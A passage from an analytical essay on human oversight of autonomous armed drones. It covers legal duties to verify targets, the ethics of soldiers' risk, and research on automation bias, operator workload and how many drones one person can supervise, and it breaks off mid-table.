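| Each strike is an attack | Makes sure that someone can assess each vehicle | Looks at the bus and spares it if in doubt | Holds fire until someone has assessed the vehicle |
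| The duty to verify follows the target (Sari) | Prepares the profile, the intelligence and the legal advice | Completes any part of verification that the weapon cannot do | May do part of the work, but must not strike while feasible checks remain |
| Verification must be complete before launch (the ICRC, as Sari reports it) | Launches only if everything that could match the profile is sure to be a military objective | Still stops the attack if a bus appears | Has a profile narrow enough to exclude a bus |

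If the launch counts as the attack, investigators would ask what the officer should have known at two o'clock. The launch was probably unlawful if everyone in the district knew that it was market day, because the officer should then have expected buses. But if no bus had used the road for months, the officer may have done nothing wrong, even though the passengers died.

If each strike is an attack, a careful estimate is not enough. Wood would ask who broke the law at twenty past two, when only a machine was making a choice. It could be the officer, for launching a weapon without arranging for anyone to check what it was about to hit. Both readings therefore place the blame on a human decision at two o'clock, but they differ over whether the officer needed a good forecast or a way to check again before each strike.

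The bus example also shows a weakness in Wood's comparison with the command centre. In that comparison, the drone killed some civilians, but they were inside a building that was a military objective. If no lorry uses the road that afternoon, the attack will consist entirely of killing the bus passengers, and it is hard to say which "specific military objective" the officer directed it at. Saying that the officer directed it at whatever lorries came only identifies a class of targets, and until a lorry arrives there is no particular objective for anyone to verify.

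### Weapons that nobody can call back

Under any of these readings, a supervisor who sees the bus must stop the attack if there is a working radio link and enough time to use it. If the officer chose a model without a link, nobody can stop the attack. On the British interpretation, nobody then has a duty to cancel it, because nobody has the practical possibility of doing so.

The Protocol does not prohibit such weapons in general, and gunners cannot recall a shell either. Our bus would travel one kilometre during a shell's one-minute flight, so a crew that has just checked the road for a few kilometres on each side can be fairly sure it will still be clear. The officer with the loitering weapon would need to know that the road will stay clear for sixty times as long.

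The officer still has a separate duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. If the army has a version with a radio link that would do the same job without much extra danger or delay, the officer should use it. There may be good reasons not to, such as the enemy jamming the link or being able to trace the signal and shell the launch crew. Even then, the officer could choose a weapon that flies away or destroys itself harmlessly if it loses contact, or one that flies for five minutes instead of an hour.

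A commander may therefore choose a method that rules out cancellation, but only if the remaining precautions make up for it, through a short delay, a small area or an objective that is unlikely to be confused with anything else. Avoiding the effort of monitoring is not a good enough reason. Varella reports that Human Rights Watch told the 2025 consultation that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. A supervisor who sees the bus half a second before impact can do little more than one with no link to the weapon.

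### Who bears the cost of a slower check

The word "feasible" does not settle the moral question of how much danger soldiers should accept to look for another twenty seconds if doing so would protect the people in the truck. In his account of due care, Walzer argues that they should accept some. In 2009, he and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit debated this with Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin.

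In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the Israeli army's code of ethics, and Yadlin, an Israeli general, ranked the people whose lives a state should protect during operations against terrorists. They placed the state's own soldiers above uninvolved civilians who were neither its citizens nor under its effective control. A soldier, they reasoned, is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and the state needs a compelling reason to put him in danger. They held the terrorists responsible for operating among civilians in areas the state does not control.

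Margalit and Walzer replied in the *New York Review of Books* in May 2009, a few months after a war in Gaza. They thought the ranking weakened the distinction between combatants and noncombatants that keeps wars limited. They argued that soldiers, who have the training and weapons to injure others and protect themselves, should not shift their risks onto people who have neither. An army should therefore take the same care when fighting among the other side's civilians as it would among its own citizens.

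Margalit and Walzer tested the rule by imagining that Hezbollah had seized an Israeli kibbutz near the Lebanese border. In one version its fighters hide among the Israeli residents, and in others among foreign volunteers, foreign protesters, or villagers brought from southern Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer held that Israel must accept the same limits in every version. Kasher and Yadlin answered in June, defending a state's special duty to its own citizens, including those in uniform.

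States plausibly owe more to their own citizens, and Israel might reasonably run greater risks to rescue Israeli hostages than to rescue strangers. But a duty to rescue is different from a duty not to kill. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not push another child into the road to keep his own safe. The supervisor over the farmland is deciding whether to kill the men in the pickup, and on that question Margalit and Walzer have the better argument. Their argument does not imply that soldiers must accept unlimited risk, and Walzer never said that they must.

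How Kasher and Yadlin's ranking affects checking time depends on whom the delay would endanger. If the pickup is still half an hour from anywhere it could fire a rocket, another twenty seconds endangers no soldier. The ranking then gives no reason to hurry, and both sides should want the supervisor to look. The army may lose sight of the pickup behind some trees, but the ranking compares only lives, so it doesn't account for a missed target.

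Suppose instead that the truck has stopped within range of friendly troops, that waiting twenty more seconds would raise the chance of a rocket launch by 5 percentage points, and that one launch in ten kills a soldier. The army would then lose 0.005 soldiers' lives on average by waiting. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the two men are farm workers, and a longer look would reveal this half the time, waiting would save an average of 0.1 civilian lives, twenty times as many. An army that refused to wait would be valuing one soldier's life above the lives of twenty farm workers. A strict ranking permits that, though Kasher and Yadlin also accepted proportionality and might not have agreed.

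Margalit and Walzer's rule would no longer require the delay if the supervisor already had strong evidence that the men were a rocket crew. If there is only one chance in a thousand that they are farm workers, the delay saves 0.001 civilian lives on average and loses five times as many soldiers' lives, so an army that cared equally about everyone would fire. The delay might also endanger civilians, since the rocket could be aimed at a town.

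These figures are invented, but they show why one countdown for every target is hard to justify. Ten seconds may be too long when a crew is about to fire and far too short when the target is a truck on an ordinary road. Often a slower check mainly costs money, because the army needs more supervisors for the same number of drones. Kasher and Yadlin's argument about citizens in uniform does not apply to that cost. Margalit and Walzer's rule suggests that whoever sets the countdown could ask whether they would choose ten seconds if the two men might be farmers from their own country.

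## How automation and the number of weapons affect awareness and workload

The right length for a countdown depends partly on how quickly supervisors can understand a scene, and on how much slower they become when the machine does more of the work or when they have more machines to watch. Researchers have studied these questions mostly with simulated air traffic control and with unarmed drones and robots.

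### How researchers measure awareness and workload

The most direct way to find out what operators know is to pause a simulation and ask them. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation at an unexpected moment and blank the screens. They then ask questions covering all three of her levels of situational awareness and check the answers against the simulation's records.

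SAGAT can reveal when an operator is confident but wrong. However, researchers learn only about what they ask, and a question about bicycles may lead the operator to look for bicycles once the simulation restarts. The method also depends on memory, so an operator who has forgotten a truck's speed but knows where to find it on the screen will get the answer wrong.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that freezing a trial is impractical when it lasts only a few seconds. They used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness after a task. Its ten items cover how much attention the situation demands, how much attention the person can supply, and how well they think they understand the situation. The score is understanding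 plus supply minus demand.

Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task, but people cannot report what they never noticed. A supervisor who missed the child on the bicycle may feel fully aware. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which SAGAT measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART had more to do with how confident they felt. SART also subtracts demand, so a harder task lowers the score even if the person knows just as much.

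The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they did. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that people can only give these ratings afterwards. A single score for a whole mission can also hide a short overload. Someone who had 59 quiet minutes and one frantic one may report a moderate workload, even if something important, such as a truck appearing, happened in the frantic minute.

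Researchers can also make the automation fail, then measure whether people notice and how long they take to correct the error. This test comes closest to the supervisor's job. But a fast reaction does not prove understanding, since a person who stopped every attack would react quickly to every error. Participants may also see several failures in an hour, so they have more reason to stay alert than a supervisor who might wait months for one.

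### What happens when the automation fails

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris ran the best-known experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants chose routes in a car-navigation task with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists. The experiment compared five arrangements: no help, suggestions, approval of the system's choice, a veto over it, and full automation. The system then failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

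People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide, and the delays were associated with low situational awareness. The amount of awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had shifted from working on the problem to watching a machine do it.

Endsley later wrote that only comprehension had suffered in the experiment. Participants still perceived the basic data but understood less of what it meant for their goals. If the same happens over the farmland, the supervisor will see the truck, the two men and the tarpaulin as clearly as ever but will be worse at working out what they mean together, which is the skill that matters most for distinction.

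Later researchers studied how these effects change with the degree of automation. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes on later stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) or does more within a stage. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use alarms as an example. An alarm that names the specific danger has a higher degree than a general one, and an alarm that also advises on a response has a higher degree still. Likewise, software that labels one vehicle hostile has a higher degree than software that puts a box round every vehicle, and the drone with the countdown has a higher degree than either.

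In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated how consistently the results followed the ranking. A score of +1 means an outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step. The table gives the average scores. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were no real link.

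| Outcome | Average link with more automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situational awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, but with worse awareness and worse recovery from failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Awareness and recovery were most likely to suffer when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. That suggests an army could let software mark trucks for inspection with fairly little loss of operator awareness, but would see a greater loss if the software proposed or started attacks.

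The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the costs. Only nine of the 18 experiments provided a figure for recovery, and only eleven provided one for awareness. Onnasch and her colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have doubled the p-values to about 0.06 for recovery and 0.10 for awareness, both above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

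Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, looked more closely at recovery. In a simulated air traffic control job, 204 students had to keep aircraft from passing too close to one another. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the other half, software resolved the conflicts itself. Each version missed six of the 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions.

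Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they did not catch significantly fewer. A controller who is twelve seconds late can often still separate two aircraft, but the supervisor in the pickup example has only ten seconds in total. The comparison may slightly underestimate the supervisor, because the students' software gave no sign of the conflicts it had missed, while the drone draws a red box around the pickup.

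Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situational awareness, so something else may explain the delay. Overload is one possible explanation for the errors in both groups. For each point that students' workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. Several findings on fatigue and trust from the team's 2022 experiment did not reappear in the new one, so any single result of this kind may not replicate either.

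### Evidence against the trade-off

Most of these experiments tested students on simplified tasks. In *The absence of degree of automation trade-offs in complex work settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the trade-off. In response to criticism from David Kaber, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and doubted that anyone could use experimental data to predict how people would perform with a reasonably complex system.

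Experiments on students may not predict how professionals perform. Professionals have practised for years, work in crews, and understand their plant better than a student with half an hour's training understands an air traffic simulator. But licensed operators are hard to recruit, so realistic studies tend to be small and can miss a modest effect.

A drone supervisor would be a trained professional like the nuclear operators, but would resemble the students in other ways. A power station crew often has minutes to discuss a fault. A supervisor with ten seconds and nobody to ask may get little benefit from the conditions that protected the operators.

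Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested different ways of dividing work between a person and a computer in a dynamic control task. According to the figures in the meta-analysis, more automation in that experiment went with better awareness (+0.60) and a higher workload (+0.80), the reverse of the average pattern for both. Research on cars is also inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, write that some studies found a suboptimal workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

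The most relevant contrary evidence comes from *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), in which 41 people each supervised four simulated drones on five-minute reconnaissance missions. The drones photographed soldiers, and the team had to classify each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each mission, the participant chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy.

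Each participant worked under four arrangements. In the manual one, the drones found the soldiers and the person classified them. In the other three, the drones suggested a label (advice), filled in a label for the person to confirm (consent), or made the label final unless the person changed it (veto).

| Arrangement | Targets correct | Stress score | Workload score | People who chose a wrong route |
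|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 10.1 | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 10.6 | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 7.4 | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 8.0 | 52.6 | 2 |

Consent and veto led to significantly less stress, less workload and more correct targets than manual work or advice. A busy supervisor might well be better off with software that does more, and an army could reasonably cite this experiment to support using such software.

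But the accuracy figures describe the drones and the person together. By the experimenters' counts, the drones overlooked two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 they found, so on their own they would have labelled 22 of 26 correctly, or 85%. If the percentages in the table refer to all 26 targets, the people with a veto added only about one correct label per mission. More wrong labels also went uncorrected with the veto than in any other condition.

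Rebensky and colleagues did not measure situational awareness, but the choice of route is a rough substitute because people had to combine the targets into a picture of the area. They chose routes best under advice, although target labels were much less accurate than under veto. People made so few wrong choices in any arrangement that chance could explain the differences in route choice.

The experiment may therefore be compatible with the meta-analysis. Both found that more automation improved routine results. The meta-analysis found the clearest harm when people had to take over after a complete breakdown, which never happened in the experiment. Rebensky and colleagues tested only missions in which the drones were right about 92% of the time.

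### Watching from the air, and for a long time

A drone may also be harder to supervise than a vehicle on the ground. Wang and colleagues had 18 people each monitor one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a hovering drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on it, and the participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. When people had only the screens to go by, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, while workload rose from 4.7 to 5.4. (A vest that vibrated to show where the danger was raised the awareness scores without adding workload.)

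Most of the fall in the score came from higher ratings of demand, which the score subtracts. Participants' ratings of demand rose from 3.9 to 5.8 on a ten-point scale, while their ratings of understanding fell only from 5.0 to 4.3. The analysis used only self-ratings, so the results show that people found the drone more demanding and felt they understood less, but not how much more they missed.

The two conditions were also not fully comparable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because danger could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone but from only eight positions on one level around the car. A supervisor looking down at a road watches a flatter scene than the one around the drone, but also has to work out what the people in it are doing.

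None of these trials lasted as long as a shift. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, reviewed experiments in which people worked without a break for 20 minutes to three hours, and found that attention generally declined. In one, people became worse at deliberately directing their attention after 35 minutes, but their automatic response to conspicuous things did not change. If this applies to the supervisor after an hour of watching an empty road, the red box will still catch their eye, but they will be worse at looking away from it to find the child on the bicycle.

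Hinss and colleagues also describe a study in which professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately tired drivers took actions they should not have, such as braking too often. Extremely tired drivers stopped making those mistakes but failed to act when they needed to. Failing to act is the more dangerous mistake for a supervisor who has only a veto.

### How many drones one person can supervise

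Armies want automation partly so that one person can run several machines. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise while maintaining the required performance. The baseline for military drones has been at least one operator per aircraft, according to a figure from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) cited in *GURU* (2026).

A simple formula for it uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. While one machine is working alone, the operator is free to attend to others, and the number that fit into that gap is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding back the machine that was working alone gives:

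fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone can search alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The supervisor can attend to five others while the first one searches, so the fan-out is six, the number of drones in the farmland scene. A full round takes 6 × 20 = 120 seconds, and the first drone then needs attention again, so the supervisor has no spare time.

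Now suppose the army requires a 60-second check of a target at each visit. The formula gives 100 ÷ 60 + 1, or about 2.7, which rounds down to two drones per supervisor. The limit is also two if the check is added to the original 20 seconds (100 ÷ 80 + 1 = 2.25). With the longer check, the army must either reduce each supervisor's drones from six to two or add two supervisors for the same six drones.

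The simple formula treats the drones as if they asked for help one at a time, by appointment. Mary Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cited, corrected it for waiting time. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost track of events and not noticed that it needs help. Her correction adds this time to the interaction time:

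fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds, the number of drones one supervisor can handle falls from six to three (100 ÷ 40 + 1 = 3.5, rounded down). If the supervisor spends 60 seconds on each check and each drone waits another 45, the number falls to one (100 ÷ 105 + 1 = 1.95, rounded down).

Even the corrected formula describes only averages, while a supervisor with a veto has to get to each target before its countdown runs out. A delay that would only waste some of a surveying drone's battery can let a drone with a ten-second countdown fire. Suppose each of the six drones has a one-in-ten chance of finding a possible target in any given minute, and each check takes a minute. Checks would fill 60% of the supervisor's time, but during any one check there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of the other five drones will find something.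 If those finds are spread evenly over the minute, five in six of their countdowns will run out before the supervisor has finished with the first target.

Giving each supervisor fewer drones would make such collisions much rarer. With two drones, the chance that the other one finds something during a check is only 10%. But even with a single drone, a check would take 60 seconds and the drone would fire after ten, 50 seconds before the check was finished. The army would therefore have to make the drones wait longer as well as assign more supervisors.

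Hunt and colleagues warn that no universal limit exists, because fan-out varies with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the machines. Their experiments suggest that fan-out may also depend on what the operator was doing just before. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 drones flying together. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewer had to say what colour it had been.

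When the number of drones dropped slightly from one clip to the next, people often reported a higher workload than if they had supervised the lower number all along, an effect Hunt and colleagues call workload residue. A change of eight or more drones removed this effect, but accuracy fell when the change was an increase. The groups were small and the patterns modest. Still, an army that gives a supervisor eight more drones when a colleague goes off shift should not assume that the supervisor will do as well as someone who has had the same total from the start.

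### One person and a hundred robots

Surprisingly, one person can run a swarm of about 100 robots, as Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) emphatically conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied a DARPA exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. Two trained commanders worked in shifts, one at a time, using a virtual reality headset to direct a swarm of small drones and ground vehicles through a mock town.

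The commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as an order to survey the outside of a building. Software then picked suitable robots, planned their routes and replaced drones whose batteries were running low. Because the commander directed groups, the exercise was not bound by the limits of fan-out calculations, which count the attention each machine needs. If a group of twenty robots needs no more attention than a single robot, one person can supervise many more of them.

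An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from measurements of its cognitive, speech, auditory and physical components, and from modelled values for visual load. It classed them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the estimates often crossed the overload threshold, "but just for a few minutes at a time", and that the commanders completed their missions.

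Even a few minutes of overload can matter a lot when machines are armed. In a two-hour mission, 3.2% of the time is nearly four minutes, enough for 23 consecutive ten-second countdowns. Overload also probably comes when the robots are finding the most things, which is when a supervisor with a veto would be needed most.

The commanders did not have to tell civilians from combatants. The "hostiles" and "non-combatants" in the exercise were printed square codes, similar to QR codes, on walls and boxes. A robot's camera read the code, and software looked up what it stood for. A hostile then appeared on the commander's display with its own icon and a ring showing how far it could reach. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm when identification takes no effort, but it did not test how many targets that person could assess.

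Other teams' experience suggests that "one person" can also understate the number of people involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, an account by another team in the same programme, describes five human roles. A commander kept track of the situation without directing the robots, an operator turned plans into orders for the swarm, and an engineer monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. A field operations officer and support staff filled the other two roles. An army could share the load in a similar way, but it would have to count all these people when working out what the swarm saves.

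Checking robots' reports adds to a supervisor's workload. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in DARPA's underground robot challenge, which allowed each team one human supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but in its first competition the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The team concluded that quick human intervention was useful. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet became larger and more complex, though small software improvements later reduced it.

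Suppose an army armed 100 robots and required a person to spend 60 seconds checking each possible target. If each robot found only one possible target an hour, the checks would take 100 minutes of work every hour. The army would need at least two people who did nothing else, and more if targets often appeared at the same time.

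## Whether supervisors catch wrong target identifications

Two people whose only job is to check targets for a hundred armed robots will protect civilians only if they notice when the software misidentifies a target. They need time to notice, but a person with plenty of time can still accept a wrong identification.

### Acting on a wrong label and missing what has none

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to: errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance from a machine, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst who approves a strike on a white pickup because the software wrongly labeled it hostile makes an error of commission. A supervisor who misses a child on a bicycle because the software drew no box around the child makes an error of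 omission.

Under a veto system, a supervisor who lets the countdown finish follows a wrong label by doing nothing, which is still an error of commission. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If supervisors judge themselves the same way, letting the drone kill the two men may feel less like their own mistake than pressing "approve" would.

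People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. People reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. A supervisor with this tendency might reject a correct identification of a rocket crew and let the crew escape. The supervisor might also kill civilians by overruling software that has correctly labelled a truck as civilian.

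### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible destinations for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had.

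A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, but they did not know that its answers were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether they were right or wrong.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
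|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants did worse than chance (50%) after the robot disagreed. Their decisions to fire changed about as often as their answers. The robot's appearance had little effect. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid had no more influence than a projection of one. Online, participants still changed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box, which is much like a red box on a supervisor's screen.

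Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them. That would have been hard in 12 rounds. The random robot disagreed in about six, but two observers who are each right 72% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would disagree in about five (2 × 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 40%). Nobody told the participants who had been right, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

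It is reasonable for an unsure person to defer to an observer who seems better. In the laboratory, people who deferred had been 49% confident in their first answer on average, compared with 66% for those who kept their answer. The problem is that a drone supervisor may also be unsure what is under a tarpaulin and have no way of learning whether the software is reliable.

The participants also could not check the symbol again, because it had disappeared. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to disagreement in that situation, but not how often they would overlook a mistake that was visible on the screen.

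### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a second set of experiments, which used a visual task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to answer. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher, also led the 2026 paper.

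In most rounds, participants then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The experimenters said the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing and training.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the claim that the AI had been extensively tested raised this rate by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

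People in the middle of the scale for AI background were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% among people with the least background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. That is plausible, but they compared different people and did not test the effect of teaching them about AI, so their results do not show that a short army course on AI would make supervisors more easily swayed by AI advice.

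Changing an answer could be the right choice, since the advice was often right. The participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment. On average they identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

### Cadets who had learned about AI

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors of commission only in the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features.

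When the AI advice was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds, and members of the public did so in 18.2%. These estimates are adjusted for differences in practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI.

Both figures probably understate how easily wrong advice misled people. They seem to include rounds in which the participant had already given the same wrong answer, so the advice had no correct answer to change. The cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft and the public 52%. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, wrong advice changed roughly one in nine of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the public's.

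A similar problem affects the paper's finding on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that people in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. The paper's total is 516 rounds with such advice, and 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524. The total must therefore include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, and keeping a correct answer in those rounds is not evidence of distrust.

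The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. But in the experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the cadets were trusting a claim about testing that they could not verify, as a supervisor does when relying on a manufacturer's brochure.

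Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The members of the public who were surveyed came from nine countries and responded in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

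Still, the cadets kept most of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, while Holbrook's volunteers gave up theirs more than half the time. Much of the difference may be that the cadets could compare a wing with a guide, whereas Holbrook's volunteers had only a fading memory of a symbol that had vanished. If a system labelled a tractor "tank", a supervisor could likewise check the label against the picture, but the picture would be less help in checking the label "hostile" on two men and a tarpaulin.

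### Hurry, workload and rare mistakes

Sharkey's account of fast and slow judgment predicts that people in a hurry will believe the machine more. The aircraft experiments fit this prediction but do not test it well. The harder rounds combined different time limits with hidden features and always came after the easier ones, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of having three fewer seconds. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes how a rushed pilot might overlook one civilian aircraft in a drone's list of targets. This fear is reasonable, but the paper supports it with argument rather than measurement.

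There is somewhat more evidence on workload. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier research in which busy people used automation even when they did not trust it. In their own experiment, participants left wrong labels uncorrected most often under a veto. *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates* summarises the results and reports that participants did not trust the drones significantly more under a veto than in the other arrangements. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical may therefore achieve little, because a supervisor can distrust a label and still let it pass when another drone needs attention.

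Rebensky and colleagues removed six people as outliers because of their trust ratings and how often they took pictures themselves. This limits the result, because an army would most want to know about people who trust drones far too much or far too little.

Rare mistakes are harder to notice than frequent ones. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen an aid perform badly has a reason to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The review supports this only in part, because it compared steady with varying accuracy and did not establish that an aid with 99% accuracy misleads people more than one with 90% accuracy.

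Mary Cummings studied these problems in the control of actual weapons, and in a 2006 paper she summarised how people come to trust a machine's conclusions too much, according to The Conversation. The missile task in her Tomahawk experiment was closer to a supervisor's work than remembering symbols. She found that people were less accurate when the computer gave bad advice, but whether they would be better off without it depends on how often its advice is good and how well the same people do unaided.

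### What volunteers and cadets can show

The robot in Holbrook's experiment disagreed with volunteers at random, so the disagreement must have caused most of their changed answers. This conclusion holds even though the volunteers were civilians.

The percentages may not apply to real supervision. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with military experience. Their participants also saw many wrong answers in a single session, which probably made those answers easier to catch than the rare ones a supervisor would see.

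Simulated stakes could distort the results in either direction. People may think less carefully when they know that nobody will die, but real danger causes stress, which makes deliberation harder. Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that they treated the simulated killing seriously. That is a good sign, but people who are reluctant to kill in a simulation might act differently when wrongly refusing to fire could get a friend killed.

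Soldiers may also differ from civilians in how they deal with authority. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study of people disobeying orders, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency over their acts than civilians did, even when disobeying spared someone harm. The study did not involve AI, and overruling software is not disobedience, but it may feel like disobedience if the supervisor's commander has said to trust the software.

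Recent work with military participants has mostly used cadets. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a command exercise with either a human or a talking robot as their adviser. They then faced a fictional war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their judgment. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

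Cadets advised by the robot changed 49% of their judgments, and those advised by the human changed 48%. This agrees with the West Point result and suggests that much of the problem lies in taking advice, whoever gives it, so replacing the software with an analyst would not necessarily solve it. But the dilemma had no correct answer, so changing a judgment was not an error. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

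Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They want others to test sergeants and experienced officers. Until someone does, it will remain unclear whether years of service make supervisors better at catching wrong labels or quicker to approve them.

### A hundred targets

Suppose software nominates 100 targets, ten of them civilian, and a person must approve each one. A careful reviewer who catches eight of the ten errors approves two civilian targets, while a hurried reviewer who catches three approves seven.

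Reviewers also reject some lawful targets by mistake. Suppose the careful reviewer rejects nine of the 90 lawful targets and the hurried one rejects three. A third person rejects 30% of all targets at random, without looking at them.

| Reviewer | Civilian targets approved | Lawful targets rejected | Civilian share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
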